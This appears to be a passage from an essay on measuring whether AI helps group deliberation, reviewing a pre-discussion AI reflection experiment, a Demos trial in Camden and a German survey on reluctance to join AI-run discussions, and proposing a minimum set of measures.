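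Some of the scoring rules are odd. A message that insults a counterargument gets 1 on the counterargument dimension, while one that ignores it gets 0. A message also gets 0 if nobody has raised a counterargument, so groups whose members all agree will score lower even if they are respectful.

The index gives credit to the person who responds, so it can miss a participant who gets no replies. Suppose Ann and Bob answer each other throughout, and Cara answers both but neither answers her. Every message responds to somebody, so the group's engagement score is perfect even though Cara's uptake is zero.

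#### Reflection before the discussion

The researchers who adapted the index to online chat used it to test whether people have better discussions with each other after talking to an AI. The 1,173 participants, all in the United States, formed 391 groups of three. Each group spent ten minutes discussing one policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. No AI took part in these discussions.

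For seven minutes before it, participants did one of three things. Some chatted with an AI that asked about their reasons, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might argue. Others wrote answers to the same questions on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had used the AI scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video (Cohen's *d* = 0.31), so about 62% of the AI groups scored above the middle group in the video condition. They also scored higher than the groups that had written alone (*d* = 0.27), which did no better than the video groups. Thinking about the questions was evidently not enough to raise scores, so something about the exchange with the AI seems to have helped.

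The improvement was small in absolute terms, at 0.23 points on an index that can reach about 15. The effect was larger in groups whose members had started on opposite sides (*d* = 0.38) and close to zero in groups where they hadn't (*d* = 0.04). But only 88 groups were of the second kind, too few to rule out a similar benefit.

Google's Gemma 4 31B both ran the reflection chats and scored the discussions, so it might have scored arguments that resembled its own higher. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored the messages, its group totals correlated at 0.88 with the originals. That is reassuring, although both models come from Google and may share some biases.

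The result doesn't show that people listened to one another more. Engagement, the dimension closest to attention, hardly differed between the AI and video groups (*d* = 0.04). The clearest gain on a single dimension was in the level of justification, and only compared with the groups that had written alone. Before the discussion, people who had used the AI reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than the video group did, but the difference was no longer significant afterward.

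Participants also rated whether they had "felt heard and respected by the other participants". It would be better to measure feeling heard and feeling respected separately, because a member whom the others treated politely but never answered would struggle to give a single rating.

The chats don't seem to have steered opinion more than discussion alone did. From start to finish, participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the AI and 0.79 with the video. Those who had used the AI made more of that movement before the discussion than those who had seen the video.

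### Members who stay silent or stay away

In Camden, a London borough, the think tank Demos tested ways of running public discussions on a larger scale. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes three online sessions in which 41 residents, selected to reflect the local population, discussed adult social care. A trained facilitator led some of the small-group conversations. In others, residents ran the discussion themselves, and software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken.

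When participants ran the discussion themselves, between 83% and 93% of them, depending on the session, agreed that they'd had opportunities to share their views. Yet some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant described two others who hardly said a word and seemed nervous. These findings are compatible, since a nervous person can have an opportunity to speak and not take it. *Action or opportunity* would also predict this pattern.

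The figures look good, but roughly three to seven of the 41 people didn't agree, and they might be the quiet ones. Demos gives no matching figure for the conversations with a trained facilitator, so the trial can't show whether people felt they had fewer opportunities without one. The account concludes that the question is still open.

Some people may choose not to take part at all if an AI is involved. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 adults representative of the German population. Each read about six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or detecting disruption, with three randomly attributed to an AI and three to people. Respondents were less willing to take part when an AI did the work, and they expected a worse discussion. The gap was smaller among those who thought AI benefits society or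 tended to see it as humanlike, and larger among those who worried about its risks.

Experience might change these expectations. The charity donors, for instance, preferred discussions with an AI facilitator after trying both. But the survey shows a problem with relying on ratings from people who have already agreed to take part. Suppose an organiser invites 100 people to a discussion led by a person, and 60 come, of whom 45 feel heard. The organiser invites another 100 to a discussion led by an AI, and 40 come, of whom 34 feel heard. The AI-led discussion has the better rating, 85% against 75%, but 11 fewer people felt heard. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation based on attitudes to AI, which a questionnaire at the end of a meeting would not detect because people who stayed away would not fill it in.

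### A minimum set of measures

A study of an AI in a group needs several measures from the same people, because the results can be good on one measure and poor on another. Most experiments so far could have collected the following set by adding a few questions and some coding of transcripts.

| Measure | How to collect it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | The central item from Roos and colleagues, once about the people and once about the AI | Crediting the group with the AI's attentiveness |
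| Satisfaction, agreement with the result and perceived influence | One separate question for each | Treating a pleased member as one who was heard |
| Speaking | *I* for messages and words among the people, the totals, and the AI's share | Mistaking a quieter group for a more equal one |
| Uptake | Share of each member's points that another person takes up | Counting the AI's summaries as attention from the group |
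| Movement | *v* for budgets, or redrafting a text without the member's opinion | Mistaking a chance to speak for influence |
| Attendance | How many people were invited, came, spoke and finished | Ignoring those whom the AI put off |

The opening positions should be private, and some groups should have no AI. If the study also makes claims about how fair the outcomes are, it has to state a separate standard for fairness, such as the gain of the worst-off member.

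Researchers should report the lowest value in each group as well as the average, since a group of five can have a high average while one member gets no replies. They should also link how heard each person felt to whether anyone took up their points and whether their position affected the result. If an AI raises feeling heard mainly among members for whom neither happened, it has made them more comfortable with being ignored.
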